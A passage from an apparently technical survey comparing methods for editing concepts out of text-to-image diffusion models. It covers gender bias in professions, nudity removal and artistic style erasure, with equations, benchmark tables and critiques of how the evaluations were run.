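Stable Diffusion also assigns a gender to professions. In one test, only 4% of its pictures for "A photo of a CEO" showed women. Chaplin can appear without a moustache, but subtracting "male" from "CEO" usually produces a woman rather than a person without a visible gender. Researchers therefore want the random noise to determine the gender, with men and women equally likely, so the strength of the correction matters as much as its direction.

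Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced an early method called TIME. It takes a source prompt that leaves something open, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that specifies it, such as "a pack of blue roses". The edit makes the source prompt behave like the destination. Let $c_i$ be the vector of a word in the source prompt and $c_i^*$ the vector of the same word in the destination, where it has taken in some of the meaning of "blue". TIME looks for key and value weights that minimise

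$$\sum_i\big\|c_iW'-c_i^*W\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|W'-W\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The problem has an exact solution, as does the first step of MACE. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method changes 2.2% of the parameters in about 0.4 seconds and does not change the text encoder.

For an edit with a single source vector $c$, the solution is equivalent to changing every text vector $d$ into

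$$d'=d+\frac{\langle d,c\rangle}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}\,(c^*-c).$$

As with MACE, a fixed change to the text embedding would therefore have the same effect as the edit to the weights. The formula also shows why the edit spreads to other words. If all vectors have length 1 and $\lambda=0.25$, the vector for "CEO" moves 80% of the way to its destination. Another profession whose inner product with "CEO" is 0.75 receives 60% of the same shift, although nobody intended to change it.

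Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 edits, such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog". After the edit, the source prompt gave the new result in 88.10% of images, up from 10.50%. Related prompts such as "a puppy" gave the new result in 69.04%. The edits also spread considerably to neighbouring concepts, since prompts that should have stayed the same, such as "a cat", kept their old result in 68.34% of images, down from 90.13%.

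For gender, they edited 35 professions towards the less stereotypical gender and searched for a separate $\lambda$ for each one. With $F$ for the percentage of women in the pictures, they measured the gap

$$\frac{|F-50|}{50},$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all pictures show the same gender. The average gap fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women among CEOs rose from 4% to 35.2%, but teachers went from 84.8% to 35.2%, well past the target. Editing all professions at once reduced the average gap only to 0.48. Making software developers more often female, for instance, also changed the CEOs.

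### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota and colleagues built Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, partly to prevent this interference. It replaces TIME's general penalty on changes with a list of concepts whose keys and values should stay the same. To balance a profession $c$, it sets the new value to

$$\big(c+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_na_n\big)W_V,$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the text vectors of attributes such as "male" and "female". The keys change in the same way. The method finds the strengths $\alpha$ by trial:

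1. It generates sample pictures for each profession, and CLIP classifies the gender of the people in them.
2. A profession within five percentage points of its target goes onto the list of concepts to preserve.
3. The remaining professions get adjusted strengths, and the method recomputes the weights and starts again.

The preserved professions should then stay balanced while the method works on the others. On 35 professions, UCE reduced the average gap from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME. Giving TIME the same kind of preservation list reduced its gap to 0.31, so both the list and the repeated adjustment seem to help. Debias-VL, which projects gender directions out of the text embedding, left a gap of 0.55.

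That comparison shows the value of checking the generated pictures and adjusting the strength of the edit for each profession, which a text-side method could also do. The comparison does not show that editing the image network is better than editing the text, because UCE's weight change, like TIME's, amounts to multiplying the text embedding by a fixed matrix.

Gandikota and colleagues also describe a problem that a list of professions can't solve. The prompt "a person" produced men in 50% of pictures, while "successful person" produced men in 88%. "A black person" produced men in 48%, and "a native american person" in 96%. So balancing one attribute or word can still leave an imbalance when a prompt combines it with another.

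### Text side or image network?

*LightFair* (2025) compares the text encoder and the image network directly. It examined where CLIP places the names of 80 occupations and found that "CEO" was closer to the average picture of a male CEO and "nurse" closer to that of a female nurse. Occupations with a larger difference in distance also had a larger gender gap in the generated images. The researchers conclude that the text encoder introduces the bias and the image network amplifies it. The amplification claim is less certain because it compares distances between texts with distances between images, which may not share a scale.

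Their method retrains a small part of the text encoder until an occupation's vector is equally far from the average images of its male and female members. The original encoder still guides the first quarter of denoising, since gender becomes visible only later. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and six occupations, *LightFair* reports these gaps, measured in the same way as above:

| Method | What it changes | Gender gap |
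|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0.73 |
| UCE | cross-attention weights | 0.78 |
| TIME | cross-attention weights | 0.65 |
| SANER | text features | 0.52 |
| Balancing Act | U-Net features during generation | 0.41 |
| MIST | cross-attention weights | 0.39 |
| ITI-GEN | learned prompt vectors | 0.39 |
| LightFair | text encoder | 0.30 |

A gap of 0.30 corresponds to a 65 to 35 split. Text-side methods ranked first, but SANER, which is also text-side, did worse than MIST and Balancing Act. The specific method evidently matters more than whether it is text-side.

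UCE made the gap slightly larger here, which is also hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it removed two thirds of the gap. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, UCE scored 0.90 and Debias-VL 0.43, the reverse of the earlier ranking. The prompts, occupations and gender classifiers differ between the papers. The researchers' own method came first in both, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either.

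The remaining 0.30 could be the U-Net's own share of the bias, but not necessarily, because equal distances in CLIP's image space don't guarantee that the embedding is neutral for the U-Net. With the new embedding, five of 100 pictures of doctors fell close to the classifier's boundary between men and women, compared with six before. The U-Net therefore still produces a distinctly male or female doctor in almost every picture, and the text changes how often it produces each.

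Researchers disagree about the main source of the bias. *FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of video generators, attributes it primarily to the text pathway, because gender associations in CLIP's vectors for 16 occupations correlate with the gender of the people in the videos. That correlation would also appear if both networks had learned the same stereotypes from similar captions. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites evidence for bias in both networks and argues that correcting only one disturbs the match between them and makes the pictures less coherent. That argument doesn't fit *LightFair*'s measurements, in which the CLIP score rose from 29.31 to 30.57 after a change to the text encoder alone. The image network can also influence gender by itself, since Zaleska and colleagues corrected most of the imbalance by steering image self-attention.

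Evidence is mixed on whether correcting both the text encoder and the U-Net works better than correcting only one. Adding *LightFair*'s encoder to a U-Net edited with UCE gave a gap of 0.31, no better than the 0.30 for the encoder alone. Adding it to a fine-tuned U-Net gave 0.23, compared with 0.38 for that fine-tuning method alone. The improvement over the encoder alone is small, within the 0.08 margin on LightFair's own score. In the tests of *MoESD* (2024), fine-tuning both networks reduced gender bias less than fine-tuning either one.

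Changing the U-Net causes problems of its own. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) shows examples in which it spoiled the texture of facial skin, and others in which the classifier used to measure gender no longer agreed with what a person saw in the picture. A low measured gap between genders can therefore partly reflect a model that has learned to change the classifier's output rather than the gender a person sees.

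Text-side methods also work less well on ordinary wording. On 30 captions from a real dataset, such as "A taxi driver from Crimea", *LightFair* reduced the gap only from 0.61 to 0.48. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a language model to search for natural prompts that bring a bias back. It tested debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had looked balanced on standard prompts, and found wordings for which up to 76% of the images showed men.

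## Nudity

Correcting Chaplin's moustache or a CEO's gender starts from a known word in the prompt, but a prompt can lead to a nude picture without containing any such word. A request for a Renaissance painting of bathers, for example, doesn't mention nudity, and Tu and colleagues found no obvious word to suppress in many of the I2P prompts. A method that works on the text therefore has to recognise nudity from the meaning of the whole prompt.

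The image network has also learned bodies from a great many pictures, and filtering the training data only partly prevents this. Xiong and colleagues detected 751 body parts in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts, and 515 in images from version 2.1, whose developers had filtered the training pictures. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 267 to 133. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the filter may not account for the whole drop.

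Some users write prompts to get around the removal of nudity. A method can do well on ordinary prompts and still fail on these, so researchers report separate rates for the two kinds of prompt.

### A nudity direction from a sparse autoencoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, look for nudity inside the text encoder instead of in its final output. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, whereas a single number in the original vector usually plays a part in many. For a token vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

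$$z=\text{Top-}k\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly each feature is present, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and Top-$k$ keeps only the $k$ largest. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat x$ and $x$. The dictionary used for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 had 3,072 features, with 32 active at a time, and represented the output of the tenth of the text encoder's twelve blocks.

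To remove nudity, Kim and Ghadiyaram encode a list of words such as "naked", "nude" and "topless". With $z_c$ for the features of this list, they change the prompt's vectors to

$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}(\lambda z_c).$$

A negative $\lambda$ weakens the concept. The experiments used $-0.5$ on I2P and $-0.7$ on prompts written to evade removal. The method omits the Top-$k$ step during removal because that step can discard information needed to remove the concept. Sparsity therefore shapes the dictionary during training but doesn't limit the subtracted vector.

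Since $z_c$ doesn't depend on the prompt, every prompt gets the same correction, even if it has nothing to do with nudity. The method is in effect the simple subtraction introduced above, with a fixed strength and applied earlier in the encoder. The autoencoder provides a better vector to subtract. When Kim and Ghadiyaram instead subtracted the unprocessed vectors of the word list, some nudity remained or the picture got worse, though they show this only with example pictures.

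Across the five blocks they tried, the share of nude pictures on I2P ranged from 0.36% at the tenth block to 3.85%. Later blocks generally worked better, which they suggest is because early blocks contain simpler features and a concept like nudity forms later. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' explanation for the damage from misdirecting the first block's output.

### Results on ordinary and evasive prompts

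Kim and Ghadiyaram count a picture as a failure if NudeNet finds nudity with a confidence of at least 0.45. The evasion column averages four collections of prompts written to bring nudity back:

| Method | Nude pictures on I2P | Nude pictures on evasion prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.80% | 87.05% | 16.71 | 31.3 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 26.98% | 18.33 | 30.1 |
| UCE | 0.87% | 17.09% | 17.99 | 30.2 |
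| SAFREE | 1.45% | 33.52% | 19.32 | 30.1 |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.68% | 16.80 | 28.7 |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.75% | 17.41 | 29.9 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.28% | 18.67 | 30.8 |

On I2P, 0.36% of 4,703 prompts is about 17 pictures with nudity, compared with 71 for MACE. Even an ordinary negative prompt left only about 35, so I2P no longer separates good methods from mediocre ones very well. The 0.36% also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts and chose the layer and strength that scored best on the same test. With $\lambda=-0.1$, for instance, 2.59% of the pictures still contained nudity.

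The evasion prompts are more informative because the autoencoder was not trained on them. SAFREE did slightly better than MACE on I2P but failed on a third of the evasion prompts. It builds a space from the embeddings of unsafe words and filters out prompt tokens that come close to it. It probably failed because evasion prompts can express nudity through tokens that are individually unremarkable. Xiong and colleagues add that changing only selected tokens leaves traces of the concept in the others.

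Kim and Ghadiyaram claim the best average robustness for their method, Concept Steerers, but this holds only among methods that leave the weights unchanged, which excludes MACE and its 1.68%. TraSCE, a more elaborate form of negative prompting, comes second in that group and took 15.62 seconds per picture, compared with 3.16 for Concept Steerers. The paper also incorrectly gives the lead over SAFREE as 20.01 percentage points, when the averages in its table differ by 29.24.

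MACE has the better average because of the two larger prompt sets. It produced 5 nude pictures on the 1,000 prompts of MMA-Diffusion, compared with 60 for Concept Steerers, and 2 on the 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, compared with 20. Concept Steerers did better by roughly one picture on the other two sets, which have about 150 prompts each. Concept Steerers, the text-side method, is therefore clearly less robust than MACE in this comparison, but it keeps pictures closer to their captions. Its CLIP score fell by 0.5 points, compared with 2.6 for MACE.

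In a small study, 22 people compared 50 harmless pictures from the original model with steered versions, judging only visual quality. They chose the steered picture 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. The result doesn't show whether the steered pictures followed their prompts as well as the originals did.

### From 751 detections to one

In the nudity test of Semantic Surgery, Xiong and colleagues removed four concepts together: "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic". They also used I2P, but they counted exposed body parts and not pictures. Dividing their totals into two groups shows how much of each comes from less explicit detections:

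| Method | Armpits, bellies and feet | Buttocks, breasts and genitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 387 | 364 | 751 |
| UCE | 106 | 59 | 165 |
| SLD | 70 | 79 | 149 |
| MACE | 74 | 49 | 123 |
| SAFREE | 42 | 40 | 82 |
| Semantic Surgery, with image check | 0 | 1 | 1 |

SAFREE's advantage over MACE is 41 detections in total but only 9 in the more explicit group. SLD, which steers each denoising step away from unsafe text, has a lower count than UCE overall and a higher one for the explicit parts. (ESD, a fine-tuning method, left 55 or 410 detections depending on which layers it changed.)

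The single remaining detection is less impressive than it looks, because the method's feedback loop also uses NudeNet. Whenever NudeNet detects an exposed body part, the method generates a new picture. NudeNet then scores the result with the same threshold of 0.6, so a nude picture that it misses would be neither regenerated nor counted.

Without the loop, 47 detections remained. This is the fairer figure for removal through the text embedding, and it is still lower than the totals for MACE and SAFREE. Xiong and colleagues present the fall from 47 to 1 as evidence that the loop counters latent concept persistence. Some of the 47 may instead have come from prompts whose text score was too low to trigger the subtraction, as with paraphrased objects. In either case, the second pass changes only the text embedding, so these pictures could be corrected from the text side despite what the image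 network had learned about bodies.

The reported running times suggest that the loop ran more second passes than the 47 detections can explain. Pictures on I2P took 4.09 seconds on average. Given the earlier times for one and two passes, about 27% of the pictures, or over 1,200, would have needed a second pass. The loop may have used a lower threshold than the final count, or the timing may come from a different selection of prompts.

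Removing nudity also appears to unintentionally damage images generated from ordinary captions. Removing 100 artists' styles left FID and CLIP score unchanged at 14.04 and 31.34, as expected when no caption triggers the subtraction. Removing nudity changed FID to 12.20 and lowered the CLIP score to 30.75, so the method must have altered some everyday pictures, perhaps because captions about people on beaches or in bathrooms score close to "naked", or because the image check reacted to bare arms and feet.

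### Why the two papers disagree

MACE resisted evasion better than the text-side method Concept Steerers in the experiments of Kim and Ghadiyaram. The earlier attack test of Xiong and colleagues instead ranked a text-side method ahead of MACE, with 1.05% for Semantic Surgery without the image check and 3.95% for MACE, where lower is better. One reason is that Semantic Surgery estimates how much nudity a prompt contains and then subtracts at nearly full strength, while Concept Steerers applies the same moderate correction to every prompt, which could leave some nudity in a prompt that expresses it very strongly.

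That doesn't explain why MACE itself scores 3.95% in one paper and 0.70% in the other, both on prompts from Ring-A-Bell. SAFREE's rates also differ, at 55.80% and 46.31%. The papers may have used different Ring-A-Bell prompts, versions of MACE or rules for what counts as a success.

Xiong and colleagues describe their 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts as targeting object removal, so the prompts may not concern nudity. However, Ring-A-Bell consists of prompts for nudity and violence, and Kim and Ghadiyaram describe its nudity part as sets of 95. Since 380 is four times 95, the word "object" may be a mistake, but Xiong and colleagues' paper doesn't make this clear.

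The gap between Semantic Surgery and MACE is 11 pictures. Xiong and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.0089 that chance would produce a difference at least this large in their favour, so the difference is probably real for those prompts. They also report that a white-box attack never succeeded against Semantic Surgery, but they give no success rate for the same attack on any other method. The zero success rate could mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was poorly adapted to it.

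The I2P results can't be pooled either, because some count nude pictures and others count detections of exposed body parts, and one picture can contain several. Suppose one method leaves 30 nude pictures with one detection each, and another leaves 10 with four detections each. The second method is better by the share of nude pictures, 10 to 30, but worse by the number of detections, 40 to 30. The detection thresholds also differ, at 0.45 and 0.6, so a detection with a confidence of 0.5 would count in one paper and not in the other.

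Even two papers that both report a share of pictures may not be comparable, as Lee and colleagues and Bae and colleagues had different starting points. Comparisons are meaningful within each table, where all methods are tested on the same prompts with the same detector. To find out which text-side method is better, someone would have to run Concept Steerers and Semantic Surgery on the same prompts, with an independent detector and without the feedback loop.

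### Removing nudity without looking at the prompt

An older method, *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), avoids having to recognise nudity in the text by retraining only the image self-attention layers of the U-Net. These layers receive no direct input from the text, so the edit does not depend on how a prompt expresses nudity.

Each training example contains three pictures: a nude picture, the same picture with a mosaic over the exposed parts, and a harmless picture. The network learns to move from the nude picture towards the censored one while treating the harmless picture as before. If it later begins to form a nude body, the altered self-attention should blur the exposed parts, whatever words or associations prompted the nudity. *SafeGen* reports that this removed about 99% of sexually explicit content.

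In the earlier worked example, this would be like changing what neighbouring patches pass to one another. It can act on content that did not come through the text, which no fixed change to the text embedding reliably cancels. However, cross-attention still receives the full description of a nude scene and adds it to the image features, so the retrained layers have to counteract it at every step. The change also applies to every prompt, so a user who wants a classical nude for an art history lesson gets the same mosaic unless the provider keeps a second copy of the model.

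*SafeGen*'s 99% is not directly comparable with the other figures because its prompts and measurements differ. Neither Kim and Ghadiyaram nor Xiong and colleagues include the method in their tables. Its design has a clear advantage in principle for prompts that evade a text filter, but these papers don't show that it outperforms MACE, which edits cross-attention and failed on fewer than 2% of the evasion prompts.

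### Letting the picture correct the text

An image detector can also decide how to change the text embedding while the model is still drawing. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do this at many of the denoising steps. As in Concept Corrector, they use the noise estimate to predict the finished picture $\hat x_0$. NudeNet then examines the prediction. Its score $g$ is the sum of its confidences for nudity with a minus sign, so a higher $g$ means a safer picture. The method changes the text embedding in the direction that raises the score fastest:

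$$E\leftarrow E+\omega\,\nabla_E\, g(\hat x_0),$$

where $\omega$ sets the size of the change. Computing this direction means tracing the score back through the detector and the U-Net to the text. The U-Net then makes a new noise estimate with the corrected embedding.

This approach avoids one weakness of subtracting a ready-made vector. In the worked example, a correction that suited one random seed or denoising step was too strong or too weak for another. Here, the correction depends on the picture in progress. The approach also needs no list of words for nudity. But all image patches still share one embedding, so the correction can't target a single region directly.

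Na and colleagues also derive what the change does to the picture. Let $q(x_t\mid E)$ be the probability of a latent $x_t$ given the text. For small $\omega$, the direction in which the model moves the latent becomes approximately

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid E)+\omega\,\nabla_{x_t}\Big[\nabla_E\,g\cdot\nabla_E\log q(x_t\mid E)\Big].$$

The first term is the model's original direction, and the second is the safety correction. The factor $\nabla_E\log q(x_t\mid E)$ measures how the probability of the picture depends on the text. If an exposed body part were equally likely under every nearby text embedding, the correction would have no effect on it. The formula thus shows that removal through the text can suppress only what the text still influences.

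In practice, the text seems to influence nudity considerably. In one comparison, NudeNet found no nudity in 8% of the pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 36% with SAFREE. The new method reached 79% to 92%, depending on its settings, and its pictures stayed closer to the originals than SAFREE's did. As with Semantic Surgery, the same detector both guides and scores the method, so Na and colleagues also report results from another classifier.

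Applying the same detector signal directly to the latent instead of the text embedding gave an FID of 26.90 and a CLIP score of 29.97 on 3,000 everyday captions, compared with 22.00 and 31.14 for the text version. The unmodified model scored 23.22 and 31.96. A plausible reason for the latent version's worse scores is that changing the latent directly can lead to an image the model would never normally produce, while a changed text embedding still leads to one it might have produced for some other prompt.

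The main drawback is the extra time and memory required. A batch of four pictures took between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds, up from 15.8, and memory use rose from about 8 to 45 gigabytes. Using less precise numbers roughly halved the memory and shortened the time to between 14 and 35 seconds, with little change in safety.

### Details that disappear from ordinary pictures

FID and CLIP score may also miss some of the harm that removal does. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called TIFA to examine methods that make a generator safer by retraining the text encoder and leaving the U-Net unchanged. TIFA checks a picture against its prompt with questions such as how many vases it shows and what colour they are.

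| Text encoder | TIFA score | Spread of embeddings, relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| original | 76.3 | 1.00 |
| DES | 71.6 | 0.80 |
| Adv-Unlearn | 63.1 | 0.72 |

DES lowered the TIFA score by 6.2% overall and by 13.0% on prompts about food, which have no obvious connection with unsafe content. This damage is hardly visible in the usual measures. FID was slightly better than the original model's, 16.23 against 17.23, and the CLIP score fell by only one point, from 26.5 to 25.5. In one example from a safety-tuned model, a bird lost its yellow beak, yet the picture had a higher CLIP score than the correct one.

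Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text embeddings of harmless prompts. With $z_i$ for the embedding of prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ for the average over $B$ prompts, they define the spread as

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2.$$

When the spread shrinks, prompts such as "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" tend to move closer together, which gives the U-Net less information about how many dogs to draw. Yousaf and colleagues also compared each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after retraining. For DES, TIFA scores fell most in the prompt categories whose neighbours changed most, with a correlation of $-0.90$.

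A correlation over a few categories can't establish the cause, but the researchers also tested a remedy, SAGE, which adds two penalties to the training of DES. One keeps the spread from falling below its original value, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. This raised the TIFA score to 75.4, close to the original model's 76.3. Attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases on average, compared with 67.6% for the original model. Much of the loss of detail was therefore unnecessary for safety.

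The finding applies to retrained encoders, and methods that subtract a vector while the model is running might behave differently. Semantic Surgery does not change prompts with low nudity scores, so most harmless prompts should keep their original embeddings. Concept Steerers shifts all prompts by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them at the tenth block, but the last two blocks may distort those differences. The evidence that both methods preserve ordinary pictures consists mainly of FID and CLIP scores, which did not reveal the damage from DES.

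## Artistic style and the choice of layers to edit

An artist's style affects the whole picture, whereas a bird or an exposed body part occupies one region of it. But users who want a particular painter's style usually type the painter's name, while nudity often appears without any explicit word in the prompt. Removing a concept from the text embedding should therefore work better for style than for nudity, as long as the prompt contains the name. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an older attention edit, allows a comparison between layers because its developers applied the same training to two different sets of them.

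### Training a model to avoid a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced ESD in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They wanted to remove concepts from the model's weights because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off a filter or a correction applied during generation.

ESD makes a picture less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. Let $P(x)$ be the original model's probability of a picture $x$, and $P(c\mid x)$ the probability that this picture shows the concept $c$. The edited model should then follow

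$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. With $\eta=1$, a picture that is 90% likely to be in Van Gogh's style becomes nine times rarer relative to one that is 10% likely to be. Bayes' rule turns this goal into a target for the noise estimate:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,E_c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon(x_t,E_\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,E_c,t)-\epsilon(x_t,E_\varnothing,t)\big].$$

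The right-hand side is the guidance formula given at the start, with a guidance scale of $-\eta$. After training, including the name "Van Gogh" in a prompt steers the image away from his style.

The model generates partly denoised pictures from the concept's name, so the training needs no photographs. A frozen copy of the original model estimates the noise in each picture with and without that name, and the model being trained learns to match the formula's combination of the two estimates. This takes 1,000 steps with one picture each.

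### Two sets of layers

ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. To see how these layers differ, Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, one generated from a prompt with the word "car" and the other from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the prompt included the word, while image self-attention contributed in both cases.

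ESD-u trains only on prompts that name the concept, but most of the layers it changes receive no text directly, so the changes can affect similar pictures under any prompt. Removing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some features of many other artists' styles, while ESD-x mostly left those styles alone. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore recommends ESD-x for named artistic styles and ESD-u for nudity, which should disappear whether or not the prompt mentions it.

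For a user study of ESD-x, they removed five modern artists or art series, such as Thomas Kinkade, one at a time. Thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist together with one further picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it:

| Further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| imitation by unmodified Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
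| real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| imitation after a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| imitation after ESD-x | 1.12 |

ESD-x removed the style most thoroughly, but its rating is far below that of a similar human artist. ESD-x may have moved the pictures further from the style than necessary, which is expected when the target points away from the concept. Imitations of artists whose styles were meant to stay scored 2.92, so the edit affected them slightly. The study didn't include ESD-u.

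### What the comparison shows

Xiong and colleagues give results for both variants on nudity and on a harder style test, in which each method had to remove 100 artists and keep 100 others. The style scores are CLIP scores between the pictures and prompts that name the artist:

| Measure | Unmodified | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts detected | 751 | 410 | 55 |
| – buttocks, breasts and genitals only | 364 | 174 | 24 |
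| CLIP score, removed artists | 29.63 | 20.89 | 19.66 |
| CLIP score, kept artists | 28.90 | 21.21 | 19.55 |

ESD-x achieved about half of ESD-u's reduction for nudity and almost 90% of it for style. This fits the explanation that text influences the image through cross-attention, so changing those layers is nearly enough when the prompt names the artist. Many I2P prompts lead to nudity without naming it, and other layers may contribute more for those prompts.

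However, when removing 100 artists, both variants damaged the styles of the kept artists about as much as those of the removed artists. ESD-x had been selective when it removed one artist at a time.

The comparison is also confounded because ESD-u trains many more weights. Cross-attention holds only a small part of the U-Net's parameters. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) also found that training the other layers removed more nudity, and it notes that each transformer block has one cross-attention module but several modules of other kinds. The larger number of trainable weights could explain some of the advantage, regardless of what those layers do.

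The training target matters too. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) describes SDD, a method that also trains only cross-attention but left much less nudity than ESD-x. The researchers suspect that ESD's negative target caused its weak result. The nudity counts of Xiong and colleagues support this explanation. UCE and MACE also change only cross-attention, yet they left 165 and 123 detections, far fewer than ESD-x. Editing only these layers can therefore suppress much of the nudity in I2P.

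The strength setting, $\eta$, probably isn't the main reason. In the original ESD experiments, classifiers flagged 35% of the unmodified model's pictures from the "sexual" prompts in I2P. With $\eta=3$, the share was 23% for ESD-x and 12% for ESD-u. Even with $\eta=1$, the share for ESD-u was only 16%.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 detections for ESD-x and 123 for ESD-u on the same I2P prompts. Training settings also vary between papers. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) trains its ESD-x baseline for 200 steps at ten times the original learning rate.

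The two tests differ in their prompts as well as their concepts. Every style prompt names its target, while many nudity prompts do not. A cleaner experiment would test both concepts with prompts that name the target and prompts that don't, and would train the same number of weights in each set of layers.

### Removing the same styles from the text embedding

Xiong and colleagues' subtraction method did well on the same 100 artists. It lowered the CLIP score for the removed artists from 29.63 to 20.75, about as far as ESD-x did, while the score for the kept artists barely changed, from 28.90 to 28.84. MACE, the best of the weight edits in their comparison, scored 22.59 for the removed artists and 28.58 for the kept ones. Xiong and colleagues used the feedback loop only for objects and nudity, so the style result comes from the text embedding alone. They took the MACE and ESD scores from the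 MACE paper rather than rerunning those methods.

A score of 20.75 is probably close to the lowest this test can give. When UCE removed 100 styles, its pictures of everyday scenes no longer matched their captions, but their CLIP scores still averaged 19.17. Since a picture with little connection to its prompt still scores about 19 or 20, differences of a point at this level are a poor measure of how much of a style remains.

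The prompts were also just "Image in the style of" followed by an artist's name, which suits a method that looks for the name's meaning in the text. The test therefore can't show whether the method removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt describes it without naming him, as in "a village under a swirling night sky, in thick strokes of blue and yellow". If that prompt scores below the threshold for "Van Gogh", the method leaves it unchanged.

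Gandikota and colleagues ran a similar test with the Eiffel Tower. They used ESD-x, which edits the cross-attention layers, to remove one of five paraphrases at a time, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then generated 100 pictures from prompts that named the tower. On average, 38 showed it, compared with 79 from the original model. They report similar results when they removed the name and prompted with paraphrases. An edit to cross-attention thus carries over to other wordings only in part, making the tower appear about half as often. It is unknown whether such edits carry over better or worse for painting styles.

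A prompt can also avoid the artist's name by using the title of a painting. ESD can learn from a single image, and after the researchers removed *The Starry Night* in this way, the model could still imitate Van Gogh's style. Removing a style might likewise leave some of the artist's best-known paintings in place, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Is style spread through the whole network?

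*DICE* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that treating a style like an object is a mistake. It calls style a "diffuse, abstract concept" that runs through all of the model's representations and is entangled with content. On this view, ordinary removal methods cannot remove a picture's style without damaging its subject. The paper takes this view as a premise, citing earlier work, and builds a method on it.

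The method starts from a prompt such as "A flower in the style of Van Gogh" and compares three pictures:

- the requested one, a flower in Van Gogh's style
- a road in Van Gogh's style
- a flower in Monet's style

Whatever the requested picture has in common with the road but not with Monet's flower should be Van Gogh's style. Since the flower may sit in different places in the pictures, the method first matches each patch of the requested picture to the most similar patch in each of the others. It then adapts canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical technique. For two sets of patches $X$ and $Y$, the technique finds the directions $u$ and $v$ along which they vary together most closely:

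$$\max_{u,v}\;\text{corr}(Xu,\,Yv).$$

Here $Xu$ lists the positions of the first set's patches along $u$, $Yv$ lists those of the second set's patches along $v$, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. The DICE version searches for directions that the two Van Gogh pictures share and penalises those that the two flowers share.

DICE then edits image self-attention. It removes the style directions from the keys and values, which Zhang, Zhang and Liu associate with texture, and strengthens content in the queries, which they associate with structure. It applies a stronger correction to patches with more of the style. Finding the style takes about three extra seconds. Zhang, Zhang and Liu report that DICE balances removing style and keeping content better than other methods.

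A good result would not prove that style is diffuse, since the method could work well for other reasons. The comparison can also fail to separate an artist's style from their favourite subjects. If both Van Gogh pictures contain a swirling sky, the method cannot distinguish whether the sky is style or content. DICE also does not handle unnamed styles, because it needs a prompt with the artist's name to build the three pictures.

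Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, provide more direct evidence. They tested twelve styles, twelve objects and twelve kinds of unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using pairs of prompts with and without the concept. At each denoising step $t$, they measured how much the concept changed the output of cross-attention along each channel $i$ of each head $h$, using the channels that Bae and colleagues had introduced. With $\bar\delta_i^{(h)}(t)$ for the average change, a concept's total activity is

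$$E_c(t)=\sqrt{\sum_{h,i}\big(\bar\delta_i^{(h)}(t)\big)^2}.$$

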